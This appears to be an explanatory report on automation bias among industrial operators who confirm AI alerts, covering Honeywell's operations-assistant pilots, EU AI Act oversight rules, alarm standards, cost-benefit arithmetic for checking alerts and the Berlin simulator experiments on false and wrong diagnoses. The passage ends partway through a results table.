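# Automation bias among industrial operators who confirm AI alerts

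## What is an operator asked to do when an AI system raises an alert?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists first described it in research on aircraft cockpits. It now also concerns operators of refineries, power stations and factories, because machine-learning models have begun to send them warnings, called AI alerts, about faults, defects and process upsets. Where the model cannot act alone, an operator must accept or reject the alert at a confirmation step before anything happens, and managers count on the operator to catch the model's mistakes.

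### The people and the equipment

Operators run a refinery or a chemical works from a control room, where screens show the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in the equipment. A network of controllers, called the distributed control system (DCS), reads the sensors and continually adjusts valves and pumps to keep each value near its target. The operator's job is mostly supervision. She changes targets, starts and stops equipment, sends a colleague into the plant to check something, and steps in when automatic control is not enough. Often she steps in because of an alarm, which is a signal from the control system that a measured value or state has crossed a set limit and needs a response.

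AI alerts also reach people outside the control room. A quality inspector on a production line may see parts on which a camera and a model have already marked suspected defects. A maintenance technician may get a message that a bearing is wearing out, based on months of stored vibration data. For this report, the main difference between these jobs is how much time people have to respond. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies. It includes a fictional case in which a model is meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. A technician with 30 days can open the machine. A control-room operator may have ten minutes, and an inspector beside a moving belt may have only a few seconds.

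### One alert, from sensor to action

Suppose a pump sends cooling water to a reactor. The flow is normally 60 cubic metres an hour, and engineers have set a low-flow alarm at 40. When the meter reads 39, the alarm sounds, and the operator can see at once that the reading is below the limit. She may not yet know why the flow fell, since a blocked strainer, a failing pump or a half-closed valve could each cause it. If she suspects the alarm is false, she has only one flow meter to check.

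An AI system adds a model that, every few seconds, compares the joint pattern of the pump's flow, discharge pressure, motor current and vibration with patterns that preceded past low-flow events. The result is a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The engineers who installed the model chose a threshold, say 0.7, and any score above it produces a message. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but also produce more false alerts. The operator's screen shows that cooling flow will probably be lost within ten minutes and that a blocked strainer is the likely cause, with a recommendation to start the standby pump.

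At that moment the flow meter reads 57. Every value on the screen may be within its limits, because a prediction is meant to come before a limit is crossed. This makes it harder to check than an alarm, since the operator has no crossed limit to look at. The score came from a combination of small changes, each of which may look normal on its own.

So the operator has to verify the alert, which means comparing it with evidence from outside the system that raised it. She can read the pressure on either side of the strainer, look at the trends of the past hour, or ask a colleague outside to read the gauge on the pipe and listen to the pump. The score beside the message and the software's explanation of that score don't count as outside evidence. Even a process reading can mislead if the model uses the same sensor. When a flow transmitter has drifted, the model and the operator's screen carry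 the same error, and only the gauge on the pipe will reveal it. CISA therefore recommends training staff to validate AI output with alternative sensors, including the human senses.

The operator then accepts or rejects the alert. If she accepts it, the standby pump starts. The log records her choice and the time, but a recorded acceptance isn't evidence that she looked at anything first.

### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

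In March 2026 Honeywell (2026), which makes control systems, announced the commercial launch of Experion Operations Assistant. The software runs on Honeywell's DCS and uses language models to analyse a site's historical data and live readings in real time and warn operators of approaching trouble. Chevron and TotalEnergies were among the companies that piloted it. Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes* describes a method planned for Chevron in which the system mines past alarms and the operator actions that brought the process back to normal. Such a system would presumably suggest what operators did the last time the plant was in a similar state.

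All the performance figures come from Honeywell, and they differ slightly. Honeywell (2025) gave preliminary results from TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, where the software ran on the delayed coking unit, which cracks the heaviest residue of crude oil into lighter products and solid coke. The software forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm incident. At the launch four months later, Honeywell gave the average for the pilot phase as 5 to 10 minutes. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), a trade magazine article by a Honeywell author, gives a figure of up to 10 minutes for Port Arthur. An average of 12 minutes and a maximum of 10 cannot describe the same set of predictions, though the later figures may well cover more events.

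The more serious gap is that the company did not publish how many alerts proved false or how many upsets the software missed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct. Software that made five correct forecasts in six alerts would be a very different tool from software that made five in two hundred. The phrase "potential events" is also a problem, because once an operator has acted on a forecast, she can no longer observe whether the alarm would have come. She therefore gets poor feedback on whether the software deserved her trust.

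In a later Honeywell pilot at the Ruwais site of Borouge, a petrochemicals company, an AI agent identified and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight", as Ford puts it. This largely removed the confirmation step. SME Channels' *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition* reports that a larger package containing Operations Assistant was due on the market in the third quarter of 2026.

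### Why a person stays in the loop

CISA gives several reasons for having a person decide before a model's output affects the plant. People are responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and the agencies add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Operators also supply context and catch errors, and making decisions keeps them in practice for when the software fails. Even Ford, a vendor, points out that a recommendation generated from isolated data can be technically correct but wrong for the actual conditions. For example, a model without access to the maintenance schedule might recommend a standby pump that a contractor took apart that morning.

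These reasons hold only if the operator does something the model has not already done. An operator who accepts every alert adds only a few seconds of delay and a name in the log. CISA also warns that staff who rely too much on AI can miss safety-related information whenever the AI misses it, and can lose the skill of running the equipment by hand.

### The terms for what goes wrong

Automation bias is a flaw in how someone reaches a decision, so a biased decision can still be right. The cooling-water operator shows it if she reads "blocked strainer" and stops looking for other causes, even if the strainer is blocked. Nobody will notice that she stopped looking until an alert gives the wrong cause.

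Complacency means checking an automated system less than is warranted by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. For example, a technician whose monitoring software has caught the last twenty bearing faults stops doing his weekly round with a hand-held vibration meter, even though one missed fault would stop the line for a week. If a missed fault would stop the line for only ten minutes, giving up the round might be sensible, so infrequent checking alone does not prove complacency.

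An operator makes a commission error by acting on incorrect automated advice, as when an inspector scraps a sound casting because the model mistook a shadow for a crack. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it. For example, the model leaves a cracked casting unmarked, and an inspector who would have seen the crack on an unaided inspection lets it through. Wrongful dismissal is rejecting or ignoring a correct alert, as when an operator who has had a week of false warnings about the cooling pump closes the next one unread and the flow does fail.

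Some people in simulated plants have followed wrong advice even after opening the reading that contradicted it, so not all commission errors happen because people skip the check.

Most of this vocabulary is older than machine learning in plants. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in a 1996 book chapter on automated decision aids, and with colleagues they divided the resulting errors into omission and commission errors. In a 1997 article, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Wrongful dismissal is a form of disuse. The term "complacency" is older still and comes from reports on flight crews who had stopped watching their instruments. All of this work concerned conventional automation, such as autopilots and warning systems, so whether the findings apply to learned models is an empirical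 question.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its article on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. The clause mentions in particular systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, and this clearly includes systems that raise alerts for an operator to confirm.

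Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable operators to remain aware of automation bias, but an operator can be fully aware of the bias and still show it on the next alert. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act concentrates on providers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14's one strict procedural rule requires separate verification by at least two competent people, but it covers only remote biometric identification, not industrial alerts.

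Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and most of the argument about plants is about whether a system is a "safety component". According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, an industrial system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, or is itself the product, and the product requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, which the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes as digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

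The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, narrowed the decisive term. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems used solely for the non-safety side of user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control drop out. They come back in if their failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's examples, which accompany draft guidelines that Mayer Brown (2026) dates to 19 May 2026, show where it would draw the line:

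| Industrial use | Safety component? |
|---|---|
| Predicting runaway pressure in pressure equipment and triggering a shutdown | Yes |
| Monitoring gas concentrations and commanding a shutdown, in equipment for explosive atmospheres | Yes |
| Detecting worn parts in a regulated product, where a failure could hurt someone | Yes |
| Predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes |
| Quality control of features unrelated to safety | No |
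| Predicting maintenance needs of a gas pipeline | No |
| Warning a grid control centre of a coming outage | No |
| Detecting anomalies in electricity-grid data to support operators' decisions | Appears on both lists |

The European Commission leaves out the outage warning for three reasons: it is one precaution among several, it only widens the options of the person in the control centre and does not act itself, and a wrong warning creates no outage. The third reason assumes that the operator will not switch loads because of a wrong warning, or will do no harm if she does. The exemption therefore rests partly on a human decision, although the article from which the system is exempted warns that people may over-rely on AI when making decisions. The first reason is stronger, because independent protection would still work if both the model and the operator failed.

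On this reading, Article 14 would probably not apply to a control-room assistant in a refinery. Refineries are not on the infrastructure list, and an assistant that only advises may not be a safety component of any regulated product. This isn't certain, because the provider's stated purpose also matters, and Honeywell advertises forecasts of scenarios "associated with unsafe operations".

The European Parliament and Council decided that Article 14 would not apply directly to machinery, and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to critical infrastructure and the other uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to other regulated products. They don't cover systems already on the market by then unless the design changes significantly, though there is an exception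 for public authorities. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, notes that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Employers at every plant in the Union that uses AI, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### Alarm standards and official guidance

Control rooms had rules for alarms long before they used AI. The main ones are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Under both, an alarm must require a timely response from the operator, and the plant should review each proposed alarm and record its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it and the action to take. Notices that the operator should know about but that do not require a timely response belong in a separate class, which ISA-18.2 calls alerts.

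A predictive AI alert fits badly into this scheme. It resembles an alarm when the operator has ten minutes to act, but engineers cannot specify one cause and one response in advance because a single model may raise alerts for many different patterns. AI alerts shown in a separate window also add to the operator's work without counting toward the alarm rate, unless the plant decides to include them. ISA-18.2 treats about six alarms an hour per operator as an acceptable average and about twelve as the most that is manageable.

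The fullest official advice on AI in particular comes from CISA and its partners. They ask plant owners for written procedures covering AI-related operations and for staff who know what to do when an AI output is invalid. They suggest letting operators demand explanations along with the outputs, but acknowledge that it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control. In the fictional generator case, one requirement is that false alarms are rare and come with enough context to act on. The agencies also want owners and operators to know how many false positives to expect from a system and how that number compares with the base rate of true positives, which an operator cannot tell from the message on her screen.

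## When is an alert worth checking, and what makes operators stop?

Checking an alert isn't always sensible. A check takes time, may delay the right action, and saves money only when the alert is wrong. Whether it is a mistake to accept an alert unchecked therefore depends on how often such alerts are wrong, how good the check is, and what a wrong action would cost.

### How a good model can send mostly false alerts

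Suppose a model examines a machine at regular intervals, and the machine has a fault in 2% of these cases. The model raises an alert in 95% of the cases with a fault (its hit rate) and in 5% of the cases without one (its false-alarm rate). These figures, and the dollar amounts below, are illustrative. In 10,000 cases, the model raises correct alerts for 190 of the 200 faults and false alerts in 490 of the 9,800 cases without a fault. Of its 680 alerts, 190 are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 28%.

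If *b* is the share of cases with a fault (the base rate), *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

positive predictive value = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If faults occur in 2% of cases and a model is right 95% of the time, both when there is a fault and when there isn't, about seven in ten of its alerts are false. A manager who has read the 95% figure may expect far fewer false alerts. Cases without a fault outnumber cases with one by 49 to 1, so the 5% of them that the model gets wrong produce more alerts than the faults do. If faults occurred in only 0.2% of cases, fewer than 4% of the same model's alerts would be correct. For 99% of alerts to be correct with faults in 2% of cases, engineers would have to cut false alarms from one in 20 fault-free cases to about one in 5,000.

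Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) also point out, in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, that a conventional alarm system with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate can still have a very low predictive value if failures are rare. So a plant that maintains its machines well will get a larger share of false alerts from the same software. *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings* (Meyer and Bitan, 2002) describes a similar effect.

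### When a check pays

Take an operator who will accept the alert unless a check shows that it is false. For her, a check pays when:

(1 − predictive value) × chance that the check exposes a false alert × cost of acting on a false alert > cost of the check

The left side is what a check saves on average. Suppose that a check costs $50 and exposes 90% of false alerts.

| Predictive value | Cost of acting on a false alert | Average saving from a check | Worth $50? |
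|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | $2,000 | $1,296 | Yes |
| 99% | $2,000 | $18 | No |
| 99% | $1 million | $9,000 | Yes |

If an error costs $2,000, checking alerts stops being worthwhile once their predictive value passes about 97%. Above that point, an operator is right to accept alerts unchecked, even though she will sometimes be wrong. If an error costs $1 million, she should keep checking until the predictive value passes 99.99%.

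The cost of a check includes any damage a real fault does while the operator waits for the result. If the delay adds $5,000 of damage when the alert is correct, then at a predictive value of 28% it costs $1,400 on average, which is more than the check saves. In that case, the operator should act first and check afterwards, provided the action is easy to reverse. Starting a standby pump is usually easy to reverse, but an emergency shutdown is not.

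If an operator would otherwise dismiss an alert, the expected saving from checking it is the alert's predictive value (the chance that it signals a real fault), times the chance that the check confirms a real fault, times the cost of missing the fault. With a predictive value of 4%, a check that confirms 90% of real faults is worth $3,600 if a missed fault costs $100,000. Alerts can therefore be worth checking even when most of them are false.

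### Is an operator who checks less complacent?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that infrequent checking counts as complacency only if the person checks less often than an optimal observer would. An operator with many displays to watch will sometimes be looking at the compressor when the pump fails, even on a perfect schedule, so a missed signal does not prove that she was complacent. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, likewise find it somewhat circular to infer complacency from the error it is supposed to explain. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency", writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

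*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to calculate the optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, by assigning costs to how people divide it. By this measure, participants in earlier experiments who had constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. The model also gave the same optimal strategy whatever the reliability of the automation. Reliability matters a great deal in the calculation above, so the optimal strategy presumably depends on which costs the modeller includes.

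But operators seldom know these quantities. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, it is very difficult to define rigorously how often someone supervising an automated system should ideally check it. Manzey and colleagues add that people in the field rarely know the risks of misses and false alarms in detail. Experience is also a poor guide. Software with a predictive value of only 90% will produce twenty correct alerts in a row about one time in eight, but Section 1's technician, whose software had caught twenty bearing faults in a row, might conclude that its alerts are practically always right. If he then stops opening the machines to look, he will no longer learn which alerts were false, so his estimate will stay the same even if the software gets worse.

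This reply is right about the individual operator, but it doesn't justify calling her complacent. If she can't know the optimal rate, it is unfair to blame her for missing it. The plant is better placed to work out the rate, because it can log alerts and record what people found, and it can then tell operators the result. Exact numbers aren't always necessary. If a check costs $50 and an error costs $1 million, checking is worthwhile at any predictive value a real system is likely to have.

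Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance summarises, would replace the term "complacency" by asking whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether they accepted it. Past luck can encourage either mistake. After a near miss with a train near Doncaster in 2015, members of a track crew said they had already walked back along the open line once that day without incident and had assumed they could do it again after lunch. Similarly, accepting an unchecked alert without incident can encourage an operator to do it again.

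### Would the model do better alone?

Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman applied the same kind of reasoning to an earlier decision, whether a plant should give a detection task to a person or to a machine. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare the expected value of each. The comparison requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. In a simplified version that counts only the costs of errors:

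expected cost per case = base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Whether a model or an experienced operator working alone is the better detector depends on the cost of a missed fault. Suppose the model misses 5% of faults and raises a false alert in 5% of cases without a fault, while the operator misses 15% of faults but raises a false alarm in only 1% of cases without one. If faults occur in 2% of cases and a false alarm costs $2,000, the operator is cheaper when a miss costs less than about $39,000, and the model is cheaper above that.

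Sheridan and Parasuraman say that the method can also compare different modes of automation, and a confirmation step is such a mode. But a plant can't calculate the error rates of the model and operator working together from their separate rates, so someone has to measure them directly. An operator who misses 15% of faults when she searches on her own may miss far more when a model's alerts guide her search.

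### Compliance and reliance

For most of a shift the operator sees no alert, which also tells her something about the machine's condition. In the example with 2% faults, the model gives no alert in 9,320 of 10,000 cases, and 10 of these have a fault. The negative predictive value, the share of cases without an alert that have no fault, is 99.9%. If inspecting the machine costs $50 and would find 90% of the missed faults, inspecting it in every case without an alert pays only if a missed fault costs more than about $52,000.

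In articles of 2001 and 2004, the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two kinds of dependence on alerts. Compliance means responding to an alert as it recommends, and reliance means doing nothing as long as there is no alert. Too much compliance leads to commission errors and too little to wrongful dismissals, while too much reliance leads to omission errors. Meyer expected false alarms to reduce mainly compliance and misses to reduce mainly reliance. If he is right, an engineer who lowers the alert threshold so that the model misses fewer faults will increase operators' reliance but, by causing more false alarms, reduce their compliance.

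The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms only make people less willing to act on alerts, or also make them less willing to trust that silence means nothing is wrong. Manzey and colleagues cite several experiments that support the first view and others, including some by Stephen Dixon and colleagues, that support the second. The second seems plausible for an AI system, since an operator who has seen ten obviously false alerts may well doubt that the model would detect a real fault.

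### What students did with unreliable alarms

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students at a Berlin university, using a conventional alarm with two states, red and green. None of the experiments involved machine learning or working operators.

The students played operators in a simulated chemical plant. An automatic monitor checked containers of the finished product and showed a red light for those it judged defective and a green light for those it judged good. The students had five seconds to send each container back for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they had to calculate how much of various chemicals the plant needed and order them. In every group, the monitor showed a red light for 80% of defective containers and 40% of good ones. Only the share of defective containers differed between groups, ranging from 5% to 81%. As a result, the predictive value of a red light,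 meaning the chance that the container really was defective, was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the scored trials, each student practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of the monitor's true error rates. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whichever kind of error it was. The students therefore knew both the monitor's predictive value and the penalty for errors.

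In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check the alarms. With equal penalties, the best policy in that case is to accept every alarm if the predictive value is above 50% and ignore every alarm if it is below. All ten students whose alarms had a predictive value of 90% accepted nearly every alarm, while those at 10% responded to only about 16% of alarms by the second half of the session. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to any alarms after many false ones. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a predictive value of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten.

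Another 16 of these 35 accepted some alarms and ignored others, although they had no information to distinguish true alarms from false ones. At a predictive value of 30%, the students who did this accepted 47% of alarms on average. Accepting 47% at random gives the correct decision about 51% of the time, compared with 70% for ignoring every alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms and settled on a compromise. An operator who accepts about half of her alerts without outside evidence is guessing, though she may feel that she is exercising judgement.

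In the second experiment, 80 students could check whether an alarm was true. They opened a menu, chose the container and saw an image of its heat distribution, which was always accurate. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, students checked most of them, and no student ignored nearly all of the alarms.

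The table shows what most students did in three of the experiments. The fourth column comes from the last one, in which students could also check but had an extra task.

| Predictive value of the alarm | No check possible | Check possible | Check possible, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignored nearly all | Checked | Ignored |
| 30% | Split between ignoring and guessing | Checked | Checked |
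| 50% | Accepted some, ignored some | Checked | Checked |
| 70% | Accepted nearly all | Checked | Accepted |
| 90% | Accepted nearly all | Accepted | Accepted |

The students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions. When they could check the alarms, students decided correctly on 98% of them if only 10% were true, but on 87% if 90% were true. The second group would have been right about 90% of the time by accepting every alarm without checking. They presumably fell short of that because some containers went past while they were busy with their orders.

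This asymmetry is probably the most important result for AI alerts. A person who ignores every alarm with a predictive value of 10% will be wrong one time in ten, and so will a person who follows every alarm with a predictive value of 90%. But the students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container and would not accept a 10% risk of letting a bad one through, although both errors carried the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made a miss seem worse, or that people may find it more forgivable to err by following an aid than by ignoring it. On either explanation, a vendor who raises the predictive value from 30% to 90% greatly reduces the number of false alerts, but also makes operators more likely to act on the remaining false ones.

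In the three groups whose alarms had a predictive value of 50% or less, students who could check completed about 61 orders per session block, compared with 75 for those who could not. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking". The published scores allow a rough estimate of whether checking was worthwhile for the group at 10%, which had about 42 alarms per 100 containers. Checking gave these students three or four more correct decisions than ignoring every alarm would have. Each was worth four points, because it turned a loss of two into a gain of two, so they gained about 13 points. They lost about 21 points from the 14 orders they did not complete, at 1.5 points each. The figure for lost orders is an average over three groups and comes from comparing different students, so the estimate suggests only that checking may not have been worthwhile at 10%. At 50%, where a guess is right only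 half the time, checking was clearly worthwhile. In a real plant, a miss is often far more harmful than a false alarm, and the students' caution would then be correct.

Access to evidence also mattered in older experiments. James Bliss reviewed his own studies and found, according to Manzey and colleagues, that no more than 12% of participants responded to every alert or to none when they could check the alerts, but up to 52% did when they could not.

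Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from the operator when nobody can check the alarm. If the alarm's predictive value is above 50%, the plant might as well automate the response. If it is lower and a miss would be disastrous, the plant should require operators to respond every time, or perhaps use graded alarms that show how likely a real event is. A confirmation step makes sense only where the operator has something to check the alert against.

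There are good reasons to doubt that the percentages apply to a refinery. The students responded to an alarm with a click, while shutting down a unit can take a crew most of a day. Their check always gave the right answer, but in a refinery a drifting transmitter can make a check wrong. The students also knew the alarm's error rate, which stayed constant, whereas a learned model's error rate can change when the feedstock does.

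### Workload, time pressure and fatigue

In their third experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether people stop checking when a check takes more work. They had 60 students inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds per check instead of eight. The students checked only a little less, and the pattern across the groups stayed the same.

In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the same eight-second check and a third task, replacing used coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. The extra task changed their behaviour much more. At a predictive value of 10% they ignored most alarms, and at 70% they accepted most without a check. They also checked fewer green lights. When the negative predictive value fell from 98% to 93%, the share of green lights they checked rose to only about 9%, whereas in the second experiment it rose from zero to about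 40%.

Heavier workload pushed people towards wrongly dismissing alarms when most alarms were false, and towards commission errors when most were correct. Earlier studies that looked at only one end of this range of reliability can therefore seem to disagree. Bliss and Dunn found that heavier workload increased the cry-wolf effect, while two other groups found that it made people comply more with aids that were right 60 to 70% of the time. In both cases, people were probably saving time by not checking.

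Merritt and colleagues, reviewing research on complacency, describe an experiment in which participants grew more complacent with highly reliable automation when they had several tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. Attention seems to move towards the tasks people have to do by hand. Other researchers tried to prevent this by putting the automated task in the middle of the screen, but it didn't work. Merritt and colleagues also surveyed 475 people online, and those with more favourable attitudes to monitoring said they would monitor more often in imagined situations (a correlation of 0.42). Personality may therefore matter, but what people say they would do is weak evidence of what operators do in a control room.

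The rule for when an alert is worth checking applies to each alert separately, but a busy operator can't consider them separately because they compete for her time. Suppose that a check takes four minutes. At six alerts an hour, the average that ISA-18.2 treats as acceptable for alarms, checking takes 24 minutes of every hour. At twelve it takes 48, and with a predictive value of 28%, about 35 of those minutes are spent on false alerts. Each check then takes time from the most useful other thing she could be doing, which may be checking another alert. An operator who stops checking under these conditions has not necessarily become careless, and telling her to be more careful won't give her more time.

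Much less is known about time pressure itself. The students in Berlin always had five seconds to respond or start a check, so the experiments show the effect of competing tasks, not of a shorter deadline. A shorter deadline might have the same effect, since each check would use more of the available time. But it could also make some checks impossible, for example when an operator has two minutes left and the colleague who would read the gauge is five minutes' walk from it.

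These experiments provide almost no evidence about fatigue. Even in the longer sessions, the scored trials lasted only about 26 minutes, too short to show how operators behave in the tenth hour of a night shift. Students who could check ignored slightly fewer alarms in the second half, which looks like an effect of practice. A tired operator may find checking harder and read the result less carefully, and both would make checking less worthwhile. But she might also trust her own judgement less and check more.

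## What happens in a simulated plant when the diagnostic aid is wrong?

In the container experiments, the students could tell from a single image whether an alarm was true. Finding the cause of a fault is harder, because several faults can set off the same alarm and the operator has to compare readings to tell them apart. A diagnostic aid is software that names the probable cause and may also propose or carry out the repair. It saves the operator this work when it is right. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports experiments on what people do when it is wrong. Dietrich Manzey also ran the container experiments, with different colleagues. The 144 participants in the two experiments described here were all engineering students, so the results are not evidence about working operators. They are not evidence about machine learning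 either, because the aid was conventional software whose right and wrong answers the researchers had fixed in advance.

### A life-support system with hidden readings

Both experiments used AutoCAMS 2.0, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. Five subsystems keep oxygen, cabin pressure (through the nitrogen supply), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges, normally without human help. Occasionally, one of nine faults occurs in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a valve that blocks, leaks or sticks open, or a sensor that fails.

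A red master alarm then lights up and a clock starts counting the seconds. The operator has to find the cause and choose the matching repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which she controls the affected subsystem by hand. If she chose correctly, the alarm turns green and automatic control resumes. If not, the alarm stays red and she has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand until the right repair is finished. A wrong order therefore adds at least a minute of extra work, which is mild compared with the harm a wrong action can cause in a refinery.

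When the aid is on, its diagnosis appears with the alarm. The operator can open all the readings she needs to check it, but each one stays hidden until she clicks on the relevant tank, flow meter or graph, and it disappears after ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know which readings each student opened before ordering a repair.

She also has two other tasks. Once a minute she must look up and enter the carbon dioxide level. About twice a minute, at irregular intervals, she must click an icon as quickly as she can when it appears, supposedly to test the connection to the spacecraft. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of earlier research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also links complacency to competing manual tasks, so a simulation without such tasks might produce very little complacency.

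### What counts as a complete check

Moray and Inagaki had objected that nobody can call an operator complacent without first saying how much checking would have been enough. The Berlin researchers addressed part of this objection by working out, for every fault, which readings a person needs to verify the diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults needed two readings and the moderately hard ones three or four. For the hardest faults, two readings left two possible causes, so the student also had to intervene in the system twice and watch what happened.

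The researchers used the log to calculate what share of these necessary steps each student had completed between the alarm and the first repair order. They calculated a second share for a wider set of readings that were useful for checking the diagnosis but not all essential. They also measured the time between the alarm and the first repair order and, in the first experiment, how long students spent on each reading they opened.

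This standard defines how much checking is enough to verify a diagnosis. Whether checking is worth the time depends on costs and on how often the aid is wrong, as Section 2 explained. A student who only wanted to save effort could reasonably have skipped some checks on an aid that was nearly always right. But the researchers had told all students with an aid that it was reliable though not perfect, and had warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. A student who skipped a necessary reading was therefore not following instructions, whether or not the time saved was worth the risk.

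### What the aid was good for

Fifty-six students took part in the first experiment. They spent a session of four and a half hours learning to find and manage the faults by hand, and all of them passed a written test. On the second day, the researchers divided them at random into four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three had aids that differed in their degree of automation, meaning how much of the work of noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting the system does:

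- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left everything else to the student.
- The advice aid also listed the actions needed, which the student then carried out.
- The action aid listed the actions and, once the student had confirmed the diagnosis, carried them out itself.

The session consisted of five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aided groups had their aid in the middle three. The aid had been right every time during practice, and it correctly diagnosed the 18 regular faults in these three blocks. It then named the wrong cause for one extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

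The aids helped a great deal while they were right. In the first block, when all groups worked by hand, they got between 81% and 87% of diagnoses right at the first attempt. Over the three blocks with a correct aid, the aided groups rose to almost 100%, while the manual group reached about 91%. The aided students also found faults faster and reported a lower workload. The action aid brought the largest gains. Students who had it took an average of 21 seconds to order the right repair, compared with 28 seconds in the other two aided groups, and kept the oxygen level within its range for more of the time. They also got better at entering the carbon dioxide level on time as soon as they had the aid, while the other aided groups improved more slowly.

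The seven-second difference is odd because all three aids gave the same diagnosis. The students with the action aid must have accepted it sooner, and they did spend less time before ordering a repair than the students who got only a diagnosis. Lorenz and colleagues had seen no speed-up with an aid that acted by itself after a fixed delay unless the operator vetoed it, presumably because accepting the diagnosis quickly didn't save any time.

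When the researchers took the aids away in the last block, students who had used the action aid controlled the oxygen level slightly worse than they had in the first block, while those who had used either of the less automated aids controlled it better. None of the aided groups had become measurably worse at diagnosis, and on average they found faults faster than at the start. The students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had therefore not simply forgotten how to diagnose a fault.

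### When checking took more work

Students with an aid checked thoroughly. On average they completed 93.5% of the necessary steps, and this hardly changed over the three blocks. However, they opened fewer and fewer of the useful but inessential readings. Manzey and colleagues see this as learning to check efficiently, which is a convincing interpretation because skipping inessential readings leaves an operator more time for the necessary ones.

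The share of necessary steps that students completed fell from 97.6% for faults that took two readings to check to 93.1% for those that took three or four, and 91.1% for those that also required interventions. On the hardest faults, students with the action aid completed fewer steps than the other two groups. Most of them opened the necessary readings but left out the interventions. Manzey and colleagues suggest that because these students never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, they also got used to not operating them beforehand.

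In the container experiments, lengthening the check from eight to 14 seconds made little difference. The longer check only added one more thing to look at, whereas the students here skipped the part that required acting on the plant. If that pattern holds elsewhere, operators will check a diagnosis less when they can confirm it only by moving a valve and watching the response than when they can confirm it on the screen. But a single group of 14 students is weak evidence for this, and the differences between the kinds of fault were only a few percentage points.

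Given these figures, one would have expected the students to catch the wrong diagnosis. They opened nearly everything they needed, the readings clearly contradicted the aid, and they had been warned that it could fail.

### The first wrong diagnosis

When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed it. In the manual group, which had no aid, 13 of 14 found the right cause of the same fault.

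| Group | Time to the right repair order while the aid was right | Wrong diagnosis of the extra fault |
|---|---|---|
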